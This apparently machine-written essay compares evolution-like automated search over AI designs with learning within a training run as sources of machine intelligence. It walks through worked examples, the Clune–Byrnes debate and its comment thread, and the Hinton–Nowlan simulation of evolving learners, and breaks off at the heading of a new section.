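# Automated search over designs and learning within a lifetime as sources of machine intelligence

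## The two loops and how they map onto AI systems

Two processes, one inside the other, give an animal its abilities. Evolution produced the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, as inherited variants spread when their carriers left more descendants. A child with such a brain then learns a language in a few years from the speech it hears. Both processes are necessary, since no child is born speaking Portuguese and a cat raised in the same house never learns it.

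People who try to build highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) face the same split and disagree about which half is the hard one. A program may have to search through a huge number of possible learning systems, much as evolution did, before it finds a good one. Or engineers may be able to write a good learning procedure themselves and let the machine learn the rest. In *Born to Learn*, a review of neural networks that get their ability to learn from simulated evolution, Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) asked whether humans can engineer intelligent systems entirely, or whether such systems need a process that humans control less.

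The answer affects development costs, because a search has to build and test many learners, while an engineer with a good idea may need only a few. It also affects how well the builders will understand the system. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind), Byrnes (2021) says that when a search does most of the design work, people cannot tell from the finished system how it learns, or even that part of it is learning. Even if people write the learning procedure by hand, they may not understand what the machine has learned. The mathematician Alan Turing expected in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little of what went on inside it.

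### Designs, agents and scores

A *design* is everything in place before an agent starts to learn: its architecture (which parts it has and how they connect), its initial settings, its reward function, the environment it will train in, and its *learning rule*, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the agent. The *inner loop* is the learning within one agent built from one design. The *outer loop* is a process that changes designs according to how well the agents built from them perform.

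In symbols, the inner loop I takes a design d and some experience e and yields an agent a:

a = I(d, e)

The outer loop looks for the design d* whose agents do best:

d* = the d in D with the highest average of S(I(d, e))

S is the score of a finished agent, averaged over the experiences that agents might have. D is the *search space*, the set of designs that the search can reach. The formula is an idealisation, because evolution only shifts a population towards variants that reproduce more. It has no list of candidates and never finds a best design.

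The agent learns from a reward signal that is part of its design, while the outer loop uses the score S, so an agent can earn high reward and still score badly on S. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the OpenAI co-founder gives the example of hunger, which evolution supplied and which now guides people badly because food is abundant. The two signals also differ in how much information they carry. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern imagines running a business where the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them. An outer loop like this is slow, but its result is hard to fake, and Gwern sees it as a check on inner processes that learn much faster and can learn the wrong thing.

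### A worked case with one weight

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) summarises training as adjusting the weights so that the outputs for a given set of inputs match the desired ones. The usual method, *gradient descent*, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats. The *learning rate* sets the size of each step.

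Take the smallest possible network, with a single weight w that starts at 0 and ought to be 3. Let the error be (w − 3)². Its slope is 2(w − 3), so with learning rate α each step replaces w by w − 2α(w − 3), and the distance to 3 shrinks or grows by a factor of |1 − 2α|. Ten steps make up one complete training run. The outer loop tries four designs that differ only in α and compares the finished agents:

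| Learning rate α | Weight after ten steps | Distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 2.45 |
| 0.1 | 2.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | less than 0.000001 |
| 1.1 | −15.6 | 18.6 |

The outer loop selected 0.4 for α, which took forty steps of learning because every candidate needs a full run before it can be scored. The inner loop found the value 3. A person supplied gradient descent, the error formula and the idea of varying α.

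Suppose the outer loop may also choose the starting weight. It will choose 3, and the inner loop has nothing left to do. That stops working once the task varies. If half the agents need to reach 2 and the other half 4, no fixed start suits both; after a single step of learning, the lowest total error comes from starting midway. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the general form of this idea, an algorithm named Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. From initial weights θ, one step on task t gives

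φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

where Lₜ is the error on task t and ∇Lₜ its slope. The algorithm then seeks the θ that makes the errors Lₜ(φₜ) small across all tasks, so it judges a starting point by what a step of learning makes of it. *Meta-learning* is the general name for using one learning process to improve another, and Griffiths remarks that this division into two problems resembles the one between evolution and learning.

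Real systems involve the same kind of choice. Before OpenAI's GPT-3 models were trained, someone had to set a learning rate for each one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists a rate of 0.0006 for the smallest model, which has 125 million weights, and 0.0001 for one with 13 billion.

### How a language model learns

A *language model* like GPT-3 gets most of its training from *pretraining*, in which the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and gradient descent adjusts its weights after each batch of predictions. The full-sized GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

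*Reinforcement learning* often follows. Sutskever describes the basic version in Patel's interview. The model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of actions or steps of thought before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score is the training signal for every step, so this stage also changes the weights.

*In-context learning* does not change the model's weights. A user puts solved examples into the model's input, such as words containing stray symbols alongside the cleaned-up versions, and the model handles the next one better. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its input. Their term covers two possibilities, since the model may learn a new task from the examples or recognise one from its training.

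### Three ways to line up evolution with AI

The trouble starts when people ask which part of this corresponds to evolution. At least three answers are in circulation.

One mapping treats training as evolution and the trained model as the brain. Byrnes illustrates it with an agent that learns to play Pac-Man. Gradient descent, the outer algorithm, edits an inner algorithm that takes in pixels and outputs moves, just as natural selection edited the brain through the genome. As Byrnes defines it, the full analogy also includes the claims that the outer algorithm does most of the real design work and that the inner algorithm is the finished intelligence, able to run by itself. He doubts that AGI will arrive that way.

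He prefers a different mapping, in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to the trained Pac-Man player. No algorithm corresponds to evolution, because engineers do the design work instead.

Large language models led to another mapping of the two loops. Brown and colleagues call in-context learning the inner loop and treat pretraining as the outer loop, so a conversation is the closest equivalent to a lifetime. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote in a post reproduced by MarketNews that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution". He means that it saves the model from starting from scratch. He still considers the mechanisms different, and Simon Willison's weblog quotes him saying that models come from imitating human data, not from evolution. Sutskever thinks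 pretraining is an attempt to fill the roles of both childhood and evolution.

| Alignment | Evolution | What a newborn brings | A lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Training | The trained model | The trained model in use |
| Training as a lifetime | Engineers' work on the code | The code and the initial weights | Training |
| Pretraining as evolution | Pretraining | The pretrained weights | What the model does in context |

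How one reads the evidence depends a good deal on whether pretraining counts as evolution or as a lifetime. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples in its input and 71.2% with several. If pretraining is evolution, the 64.3% is a success for the outer loop, an automated process that filled the system with knowledge before its "life" began. The inner loop then accounts only for the extra 6.9 points, some of which may come from the examples making clear what kind of answer is wanted. If pretraining is a lifetime, the 64.3% instead shows how far ordinary learning can go under a rule that people wrote.

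Usage has not settled since then. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) uses "outer loop" for the algorithm that changes the weights and "inner loop" for whatever procedure the trained network carries out through its temporary activity. It stresses that the two loops can differ in their learning rates and in how they update. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the phases of training inner loops and places the choices people make between phases in the outer loop. For in-context learning, it calls the pretrained model the inner loop and describes the outer loop as guided by the examples in the prompt, which is nearly the reverse of how Brown and colleagues use the terms.

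Part of the confusion comes from counting only two levels. Wang describes three in nature. Evolution supplies very general expectations about the world, a lifetime adds skills such as finding one's way around a city, and quick adaptation helps someone find a particular restaurant in a new one. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built all three into one experiment with networks of 70 neurons. In the innermost loop, a network receives two signals, holds them in memory and responds. The middle loop is the network's lifetime, 400 such trials of a single task, during which rewards change its connections. In the outermost loop, simulated evolution alters the network's initial weights and how readily each connection changes, and scores the result by the average error over the last 100 trials. Miconi points out that a typical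 meta-learning paper would call the middle loop the outer loop.

From here on, "inner loop" means the training run that leads from the initial weights to the finished model, and "outer loop" means whatever changes designs between runs. This treats training as the equivalent of an animal's lifetime. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (the "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in what AI systems can do) that the animals of one generation go through many billions of steps of learning and then die. Selection acts on what they pass on, whereas gradient descent works directly on the network that people will later use, so training looks much more like learning than breeding. In-context learning keeps its own name. Where an experiment trains one network over many short tasks so that it learns within each of them, a single task counts as the lifetime,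 or inner loop, and the training around it counts as the outer loop.

Under this kind of convention, most of a language model's knowledge comes from the inner loop by definition, so the label alone cannot support any argument about where intelligence comes from.

### Human design as the third source

In 1950, Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might program an adult mind directly in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested programming a child's mind and educating it instead. Since nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection.

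He expected this to go faster than evolution because the experimenter need not rely on random changes. Someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a remedy. This is the main reason to distinguish *human design*, in which engineers invent and test a design themselves, from *automated search*, in which a program runs the outer loop. Both use results to change designs, but an engineer can use anything known about why a design failed, whereas the program in the worked case had only a score for each of its four runs.

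Much practical work combines human design with automated search. A program may choose the learning rate or the number of layers in a network while people write everything else, including the list of things the program may vary. Byrnes counts such cases as human design because people still design most of the learning algorithm and can understand it. At the other extreme, a search might start from simple operations and assemble a learning rule that nobody had thought of, but people would still have chosen the operations and the score used to judge the results. Wang observes that meta-learning moves the engineering problem up a level, from building a model that learns to building a model of learning itself.

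Machine intelligence therefore has three sources: automated search, learning in the inner loop, and the people who write the learning algorithm. Their shares do not simply add up to 100%, because the value of learning depends on the design it runs in. In the one-weight case, removing the inner loop leaves the agent 3 away from its target, while keeping it with the worst learning rate leaves the agent 18.6 away. An informative experiment varies one source and holds the other two fixed. Commercial models seldom allow that comparison, because a new release may differ from the last in its code, data and amount of training all at once.

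## Arguments for and against automated search as the main designer

Clean comparisons are rare, so people have mostly argued about the three sources from general considerations, such as the history of engineering, how much computation a search takes and how complicated a good learning rule has to be. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, urges researchers to automate as much of the design as possible. Steven Byrnes (2021) takes the other side in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. They agree on more than one might expect, and most of their disagreements are testable.

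### Clune's case for search

An *AI-generating algorithm*, or AI-GA, would start from something simple and learn everything that general AI requires, including how to learn. Clune contrasts it with a manual approach, which he thinks most machine learning researchers were following in 2019 without saying so. In the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and someone then has to combine them. His partial list of candidate blocks has nearly sixty entries, ranging from convolution (running the same small pattern detector over every part of an image) to causal reasoning and theory of mind.

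He thinks fitting the blocks together is a Herculean job that people rarely mention. A block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and anyone debugging the machine would face dozens of interacting parts, many of them opaque. The successful combinations he cites joined roughly six to thirteen blocks. Combining all the blocks might take something like the Apollo programme, whereas researchers are rewarded for working in small teams that publish a few papers a year.

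The number of possible designs is a problem for a search program as well as for an engineer. Even if each of sixty blocks came in one version and the only decision were whether to include it, there would be about 10¹⁸ different machines. A program has the advantage only if its trials take little compute, or if it guesses which combinations are promising about as well as an engineer does.

Clune's plan for an AI-GA has three pillars. First, a program would search for architectures, because animal brains consist of many different modules wired together in particular ways and he finds it daunting to design anything like that by hand. Second, a program would search for learning algorithms. It could look for good initial weights for an existing rule, as Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning does, or train a network until its internal activity amounts to a learning procedure, perhaps a better one than anybody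 has written. Third, a program would generate the environments agents learn in, give each a reward, and put them in a sensible order.

Clune expects the environments to be the hardest part, and in 2019 hardly anyone had worked on them. The best-known successes came from self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent gets better as it does. Self-play produced very strong players of Go and the video game Dota. But the game itself stays fixed, and Clune points out that an agent won't learn to drive or write poetry by playing Go, however much it plays.

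A program that generates environments also needs some measure of a good one. Rewarding intelligence directly will not work, at least early on. Clune borrows Stanley and Lehman's example of breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score the same, so selection would have no differences to act on. A score can also lead the search away from its goal. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Clune leaves the choice of measure as one of the key open questions. In the notation used earlier, his program would choose almost everything in the design d, but somebody still has to write the score S.

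Much of Clune's optimism comes from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, programmers first wrote whole systems by hand, which worked badly. Then they hand-designed features, such as HOG and SIFT, and let a program learn how best to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to learn the features too, and performance improved. Clune sees the same progression in speech recognition and translation, and he thought network architectures were next. He reported that architecture search had set a record on CIFAR, a standard set of images for testing classifiers, and held the record on the larger ImageNet at the time. He expects the same shift from hand design to learning in the methods of machine learning themselves.

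The vision example is weaker evidence than Clune needs. Networks that learned their own features displaced HOG and SIFT, but people had written the networks' architecture and learning rule. The inner loop took over engineers' work, and the outer loop contributed little. Byrnes makes a similar point about "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Clune cites Sutton for the view that simple methods win in the long run if they can absorb a lot of computation. Byrnes reads the essay as a warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess, and notes that every success in it is a learning algorithm that a human wrote. The evidence that the trend extends to designs is therefore limited to the architecture results and some early work on learned settings and learning rules, which is a much shorter record.

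Clune's other main argument is that search is the only approach certain to work, because it has already worked once. Darwinian evolution is a very simple algorithm, and it got from the first replicators to the human mind. This shows that a process with no foresight or understanding can produce general intelligence, but not that it can do so with a practical amount of computation. Clune acknowledges that evolution used unfathomable amounts, and he wants to find out which of its features mattered so that a program can keep those and skip the rest. Evolution also had an environment from the start, full of other organisms that kept changing. Building such an environment is the task of Clune's third pillar.

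On balance, he thinks an AI-GA is more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he is highly uncertain. An AI-GA can use extra computing power as soon as it becomes available, and a small team can start on one today without waiting for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. He thinks researchers should pursue both paths whatever happens. If an AI-GA produced general AI first, people would probably not understand the resulting machine and would still want to build one by hand to learn how it works.

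### The forecast that Byrnes rejects

Byrnes rejects the full evolution analogy, a forecast in which an outer algorithm finds an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the designing, and the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself. His argument applies only to forecasts with all three parts, and he doesn't claim that automated search is useless. He counts gradient descent as an outer algorithm, so his argument covers both a search between training runs and a single run that is supposed to produce a network able to learn unaided afterwards.

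If the condition about design work is not met, the program only tunes settings inside an algorithm people wrote. Byrnes finds it entirely plausible that AGI development will include such tuning, since trying many values is sometimes the best way to settle a trade-off.

Another possibility is that the inner algorithm isn't enough on its own, and the outer one has to keep running while the system is in use. Byrnes considers this likely because he thinks people work this way. Someone who hears a hard question can learn while thinking about it, without needing evolution to produce a more capable descendant.

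These arguments have little bearing on Clune's third pillar, the automatic generation of training environments. Byrnes expects programmers to write the learning algorithm, plug in whatever reward function is easy, and proceed by trial and error. His prediction would still hold if a program generated all the training environments.

### The record of engineering

Byrnes begins with what he calls outside views, judging the case by the record of similar cases. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested prototypes, rather than breeding generations of flying machines. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, and the first robot builders from the way animals move. In artificial photosynthesis, which aims to turn sunlight into chemical fuel, Byrnes knows of no evolution-like search except on narrow questions, such as which molecule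 to put in one spot of a system that people designed.

A commenter replied that machine learning is the exception because it already depends on enormous automated searches, training being one. Its early successes all came from such searches, so its later ones might too. Byrnes largely conceded the point, writing that "Outside views only go so far". He added that roboticists probably wouldn't think of evolving a flapping robot even if that were the best method, whereas machine learning researchers would. This concession undermines most of his argument, because the historical record covers only the methods engineers tried, and some had no way to try automated search. The Wright brothers, for example, had no computer on which to simulate generations of aeroplanes.

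Byrnes's other outside-view argument is that people invented every learning algorithm his readers have heard of. These include convolutional networks and temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts a prediction of future reward to agree with the prediction made a moment later. He gives AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, as a recent example. Its learning procedure has many components, and people wrote all of them except perhaps the values of some settings.

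The angriest response came from a commenter who called Byrnes's post "pretty strawmanish" and listed work it had ignored, including Clune's paper, AutoML-Zero (a search for learning algorithms) and the evolving populations of agents behind AlphaStar. The commenter also cited a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had arrived at TD learning, the kind of result Byrnes seemed to think never happened. Another commenter defended Byrnes, partly on the grounds that the evolution analogy is so vague that a critic has to spell it out before criticising it.

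Byrnes responded to the Co-Reyes example by pointing out how much of the algorithm came from people. To run the best algorithm from that search, he would first write probably thousands of lines of code that reflect what people know about reinforcement learning. Then he would add the one piece the search had found, a short formula for the error to minimise. The search's designers had also made sure that the search space could express existing algorithms, including TD learning. Byrnes thinks outer loops are too slow to supply enough information for much more than this.

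This is a convincing reply about that particular search, but it also shows an ambiguity in what Byrnes means by a lead designer. He asks both how much of the finished system came from the search and whether people can understand why the result learns. He counts the Co-Reyes formula as a modest contribution partly because its discoverers could explain it. But people can understand things they could not have invented. A search might one day produce a short, clear learning rule that nobody had thought of in fifty years of trying, and it would be odd to credit people with the rule because they could understand it.

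The commenter who had called machine learning an exception also argued that gradient descent has already produced a learning algorithm by Byrnes's own description, which is something that can read a book and then understand the subject better. GPT-3 can read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it. If Byrnes excludes such cases because nobody understands how they work, then of course only human inventions remain. Byrnes added a note to the post admitting that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but he doubts it is the right type of learning for an AGI. The commenter concluded that, given slow progress in meta-learning, the fully automated route would probably need more computation than previously estimated, perhaps 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, but had not been ruled out.

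### Cheap to run and very complicated

Byrnes wants programs to learn how to classify images but not how to learn. He justifies this distinction by arguing that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write.

Automated search suits an image classifier because the classifier runs thousands of times a second, so gradient descent can test and adjust it millions of times, and because it has to contain a huge amount of detail, such as the shape and colour of trucks. It suits a learning algorithm less well. People often run one for weeks on a supercomputer, which leaves time for few trials, and Byrnes thinks it works by a few general principles: following the slope of the error, expecting to see again what it has seen before, and assuming that things consist of other things and stay close together in time and space. On this argument,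 engineers should write the learning algorithm themselves and let it learn details such as what trucks look like.

The objection about cost depends on the price of computing. Clune agrees that architecture search is expensive but replies that training deep networks was also expensive in 2010. He also mentions shortcuts, such as models that predict how well a design will perform without training it fully. How much these shortcuts help depends on whether quick, small trials favor the same designs as long ones would, which can only be determined by experiment.

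The claim that good learning rules are simple is more doubtful. Every learning rule on Byrnes's list was invented by a person, and people invent things simple enough for them to understand. Complicated learning rules that work much better might exist, but they would be missing from the list. We therefore can't tell from the list whether good learning rules are simple in general or only the ones people are able to find.

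Byrnes's better evidence is GPT-3, which learned and used a common-sense picture of the world even though it comes from a simple learning algorithm with what he calls a "ridiculously simple objective". This shows that simple learning rules can produce capable systems, but a complicated rule might produce a more capable one, or an equally capable one from much less data.

The claim also seems to conflict with Byrnes's discussion of efficiency, where he says that an AGI will probably need several subsystems that do different kinds of calculation and names half a dozen or more in the brain. That sounds closer to Clune's long list of blocks than to a few general principles. The two positions can be reconciled, because a system with ten understandable parts is still much smaller than the contents of a trained network. A commenter who had read a draft expected much more hidden structure, with hundreds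 of brain-like regions whose workings the outer algorithm determines. Byrnes guessed that the wiring between such regions would take hundreds or low thousands of bits to specify, not millions, and suggested that he and the commenter might mostly be disagreeing about words.

One objection to the view that learning rules are simple is that evolution took billions of years to produce a technological civilisation. Byrnes replies that a good learning algorithm doesn't guarantee general intelligence, which also depends on brain size, rewards and surroundings. Early humans also had a chicken-and-egg problem, since sharing ideas is useful only if others listen, and listening is useful only if others have ideas to share. He compares the absence of AGI in 2021 to the absence of GPT-3 in 2015, when nobody had yet invented the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3. These replies are fair, but they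 would explain almost any delay, so the delay is weak evidence for either side.

Better evidence would come from learners that no person designed, such as brains. Learning rules that a search built from very basic operations would also qualify, especially if people gave the search no hints about what a good rule looks like.

### Five ways of coming to understand the world

Byrnes next asks how a finished system would acquire understanding, by which he means a web of concepts that keeps growing as new ideas build on old ones. He distinguishes five cases and thinks the evolution analogy fails or looks unlikely in each.

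| Case | Where the understanding comes from | Byrnes's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outer algorithm keeps changing the system while it is in use | Likely, but outside the analogy, because the inner algorithm isn't enough by itself |
| 2 | Each new learner starts with no knowledge and builds its own | How evolution did it, but too slow for engineers |
| 3 | Knowledge passes from one version of the learner to the next | Plausible, if people design the place where the knowledge sits |
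| 4 | People write the starting knowledge and the learner extends it | Human design again, since people choose how to store knowledge |
| 5 | Training provides the starting knowledge and an ability to extend it alone | Unlikely, though he calls this the weakest link in his argument |

One of his examples illustrates the difference between Case 1 and the rest. A learner believes that demand usually falls when prices rise, then reads that many studies find no loss of jobs from a minimum wage, and has to reconcile the two. A person does this by the same process at school and at work. In GPT-3, gradient descent does it during training by changing the weights. If the contradiction comes up later in a conversation, the network has only its *activations* to work with, which are the temporary values it computes from its input.

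Case 2 depends on how long each learner has to train. A child needs years to build a common-sense model of the world, and Byrnes thinks an early AGI program would need at least weeks or months per attempt, and quite possibly more than a year. Programmers would not wait through thousands of such attempts while a search made one small change at a time. They would look at what went wrong, form a hypothesis and run smaller tests, and so would be designing the learner themselves. Byrnes grants that no law of physics stops a machine from building such a model in a millisecond. His estimate assumes that a search has to score each learner on the whole job. If success on short tasks predicts success on long ones, a search can use the short ones and avoid most of the wait.

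In Case 3, programmers save time by keeping what the last version learned. Pope observed that animals die with whatever they have learned, so this would already be an improvement on evolution. Byrnes argued that keeping this knowledge requires a separate compartment for it, which people would have to design. A commenter disagreed, saying that an evolutionary search could copy chunks of a learned brain into the offspring whenever that helps. Byrnes answered that if knowledge and learning machinery are mixed together, nobody can tell which chunks contain which. Scrambling parts of the system to see what breaks might reveal this, but it would take a lot of work and be prone to error. Byrnes admitted that his argument didn't disprove the scenario, but he still considered it "unlikely".

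Case 5 is the one that resembles a large language model. Byrnes doubts it partly because a system that already knows a subject gains less from learning how to learn it. He also thinks this route means solving the central problem of AGI twice, first with a human-written algorithm that builds up understanding in the weights during training, and then with an algorithm nobody understands that does the same in the activations afterwards. He expects programmers to manage the first, struggle with the second and fall back on Case 1 by leaving the human-written algorithm switched on.

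But "solving the problem twice" is less of a drawback than it sounds, because people would only have to solve it once. Training might produce the other solution as a by-product. GPT-3's in-context learning arose from training to predict text, although Brown and colleagues allowed that some of it may be recognition of familiar tasks. It is still unclear how far a by-product like this can develop.

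Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Byrnes on this in the comments. He said that GPT-3 can already do what Byrnes thinks it can't, which is to work through some examples and then rely on that work to produce an answer. For longer learning, he suggested an external memory, which would let an AI system learn linear algebra by writing notes instead of changing its weights. Shah suggested that their main disagreement was over whether anyone can build a reasonably efficient AGI that doesn't edit its own weights after training, which he thought was possible. He wouldn't be surprised if constant editing turned out to be somewhat more efficient, but he would be surprised if it were many orders of magnitude more efficient. He expected developers to retrain their systems periodically, with days or more of use in between.

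Byrnes agreed that this was the crux, but preferred "effective" to Shah's "efficient". He asked Shah to imagine learning bicycle repair. After a while, a mechanic knows thousands of connected facts about how a chain looks, sounds and feels when something is wrong, and the right one comes to mind at the right moment. A notebook can hold the same facts, but the more the mechanic writes in it, the harder it gets to find the relevant one. In his view, a system that can't add to its structured knowledge will be limited in what it can do, however much computing power it has.

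The most awkward reply for Byrnes came from the commenter who had read his draft. The commenter agreed that it would be strange for an AI system to keep its English in the weights and its French somewhere else, and that AGI will have to edit its weights during use, but bet that the editing would follow an update rule that training had produced. That would combine the constant learning of Case 1 with a learning rule no human wrote. It would also preserve most of the evolution analogy, since evolution built brains that change their own connections.

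### The run-time penalty

The last argument is about how fast an AGI algorithm will run once a search has found it. Byrnes first compares two computers running trained networks of the same architecture, one predicting English words and the other predicting pixels. Their chips carry out almost exactly the same operations in the same order, only on different numbers. If the computers are instead running ordinary programs, such as a Fourier transform (which breaks a signal into its frequencies) on one and the sorting algorithm quicksort on the other, their chips do different things from moment to moment. Programmers and compilers, the software that turns code into chip instructions, have fitted each program to the hardware.

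The sorting computer and the Fourier computer could also run in lockstep with the help of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any program by reading and writing symbols on a long tape. Byrnes would write both programs as inputs for the same machine and have each computer simulate it one step at a time. The two chips would then do essentially the same work while one sorted and the other computed a Fourier transform, but both would run far more slowly, probably by many powers of ten.

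He thinks an algorithm inside a network is often in this position. If the algorithm needs to store and look up data, and the programmers didn't know that, training may build a clumsy memory out of matrix multiplications even though the chip already has a good one. A team that understood the algorithm would use the chip's memory. Sometimes the network's operations happen to suit the algorithm, and then there is no loss.

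The commenter who had called machine learning an exception doubted that the loss is large. Engineers can choose an architecture that fits the best available hardware, and training can then find ways to use the operations that the hardware runs quickly. For any two algorithms, the overhead is at most a factor of two, because one could build circuits for both side by side and leave one idle. The commenter expected the overhead to stay well below a factor of ten for almost every algorithm people care about.

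Byrnes replied with the example of the LSTM, an older type of network that carries a small running memory. He asked how an LSTM would ever come to do tree search, in which a program plays through possible moves, returns to the starting position and updates its estimates. He thought it would be orders of magnitude slower, but agreed that somebody could investigate this properly. He expected the objection that nobody would use a plain LSTM because better architectures exist, and said this was his point, since people keep improving the design.

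Neither of them measured how poorly algorithm and hardware are matched in a modern network. The Turing machine example shows that a bad match can be ruinously slow, but a modern network performs huge numbers of multiplications at once instead of moving along a tape, so its match may not be as bad. A network that can call an ordinary sorting program also doesn't have to sort by multiplying matrices. Brains seem to have avoided the problem altogether. Byrnes himself describes different parts of the brain as having different low-level circuits, so evolution was shaping the hardware along with the algorithm.

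The penalty also matters only if people could have written the algorithm themselves. An image classifier's procedure is also encoded in its weights, and people accept this because nobody can write a better one by hand. Byrnes accepts that the efficiency argument won't persuade someone who thinks people can't design AGI. The argument therefore depends on the earlier claim that learning rules are simple.

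The argument doesn't apply to a search that produces readable code, because the slowness comes from hiding an algorithm inside a network. The same code runs equally fast whether a person or a program wrote it. Byrnes says that a search over assembly code, the instructions a chip carries out directly, would solve the problem, but he doesn't think it is feasible. Some searches are less ambitious than that but still do much more than tune a learning rate. The Co-Reyes search, for example, assembled formulas from a fixed set of operations, and its result runs as fast as if a person had written it. The remaining doubt about such searches is whether they can find anything important.

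### What would show either side to be wrong

Clune's forecast is hard to refute. He expects hand-made systems to do better in the near and middle term, as HOG and SIFT did before 2012, and he allows that the manual path may reach general AI first, so today's hand-made successes don't count against him. His premise that learned solutions displace hand-made ones at every level is easier to test. If it is true, growing computing power should let searches take over architectures first and learning rules after that, and what they find should beat the best human work in systems people use. If people keep inventing the important designs while programs adjust the settings, then the trend stopped at features like HOG and SIFT.

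Byrnes takes a clearer position. He would be wrong if a search produced a leading learning algorithm and its programmers couldn't explain why it learned. In 2021 he knew of no such result and took that as evidence for his view. He would also be wrong if a trained network with fixed weights could keep building new understanding for as long as anyone used it, since he says the evolution analogy would then plausibly hold. If a search instead found an excellent learning rule that people could understand, that would not be the outcome he argues against, but it would weaken his claim that learning rules are well suited to human design.

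Shah's view would be less plausible if systems with fixed weights and large memories stopped improving, then improved greatly once their weights were changed. The commenter who bet on a learned update rule also proposed a test. If deployed systems simply continue with ordinary gradient descent at a lower learning rate, that would support Byrnes's view. A search that finds a slightly better learning rate would be weak evidence for either Byrnes or Clune, because Byrnes already expects that and Clune's view requires much more.

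## What simulations of evolving learners show

Clune and Byrnes disagree about how much computation a search over learners would take, and neither could run one as large as they had in mind. Simulations make both the search and the learning small enough for a computer to finish. In the best-known one, described in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested whether learning within a lifetime could help evolution find something it would otherwise miss, even though no organism passes on what it has learned.

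### Twenty switches

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can put its connection in, leave it out, or install a switch that the organism sets itself. Only one complete network is useful, and having 19 of the 20 connections right is no better than having none right. Hinton and Nowlan compare the useful network to a needle in a haystack and chose this case because it is so hard for evolution.

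Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, lists the settings. The useful network has all 20 connections. The population has 1,000 organisms, and at the start a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are open, meaning left to learning. An organism gets up to 1,000 guesses in its life, each a new random setting of all its open switches, and it stops if it hits the useful network. Its fitness is

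F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i)/1,000

where i is the number of guesses it used. An organism born with the whole network scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each child gets a mixture of two parents' genes.

Without learning, every gene would be either right or wrong from birth. The chance of getting all 20 right would be 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576), and fifty generations of 1,000 organisms make only 50,000 attempts. With learning, an organism can succeed as long as none of its genes is wrong. The chance of that is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so the starting population contains about three such organisms. Most of them will still fail, because they have about 13 open switches on average, and 1,000 guesses cover only a fraction of the 8,192 combinations. But the expected number of successes is about 0.6 per 1,000 organisms, so one is likely within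 the first few generations.

After that, selection has something to work with. Averaging the fitness formula over the luck of the guesses gives these values for organisms with no wrong genes:

| Open genes | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20 |

Without learning, every row except the last would be 1. Learning makes the values rise gradually instead of jumping at the last row, so evolution can progress toward that row one gene at a time.

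In the simulation, wrong genes soon disappeared. After 50 generations, about 55% of genes were correct and 45% were open, or roughly eleven and nine per organism. Hinton and Nowlan explain the leftover open genes by weak selection, since a few guesses are enough to set the last few switches. The table supports this for the last five or so open genes, but an organism with eight does much better than one with nine. Chance probably matters too, because in a small population an open gene can spread to everyone by luck, leaving no correct version to select. Turney describes a longer run by Harvey, in which open genes kept getting rarer for 500 generations but never vanished, because random mutation kept producing new ones.

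Learning reduced the number of organisms needed here, but not the number of trials. The first generation alone makes about a million guesses, roughly as many as there are possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan would reply that a guess takes far fewer resources than producing another animal. The opposite may be true for AI, because a program can create a new agent with very little computation and then spend weeks training it.

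### The Baldwin effect

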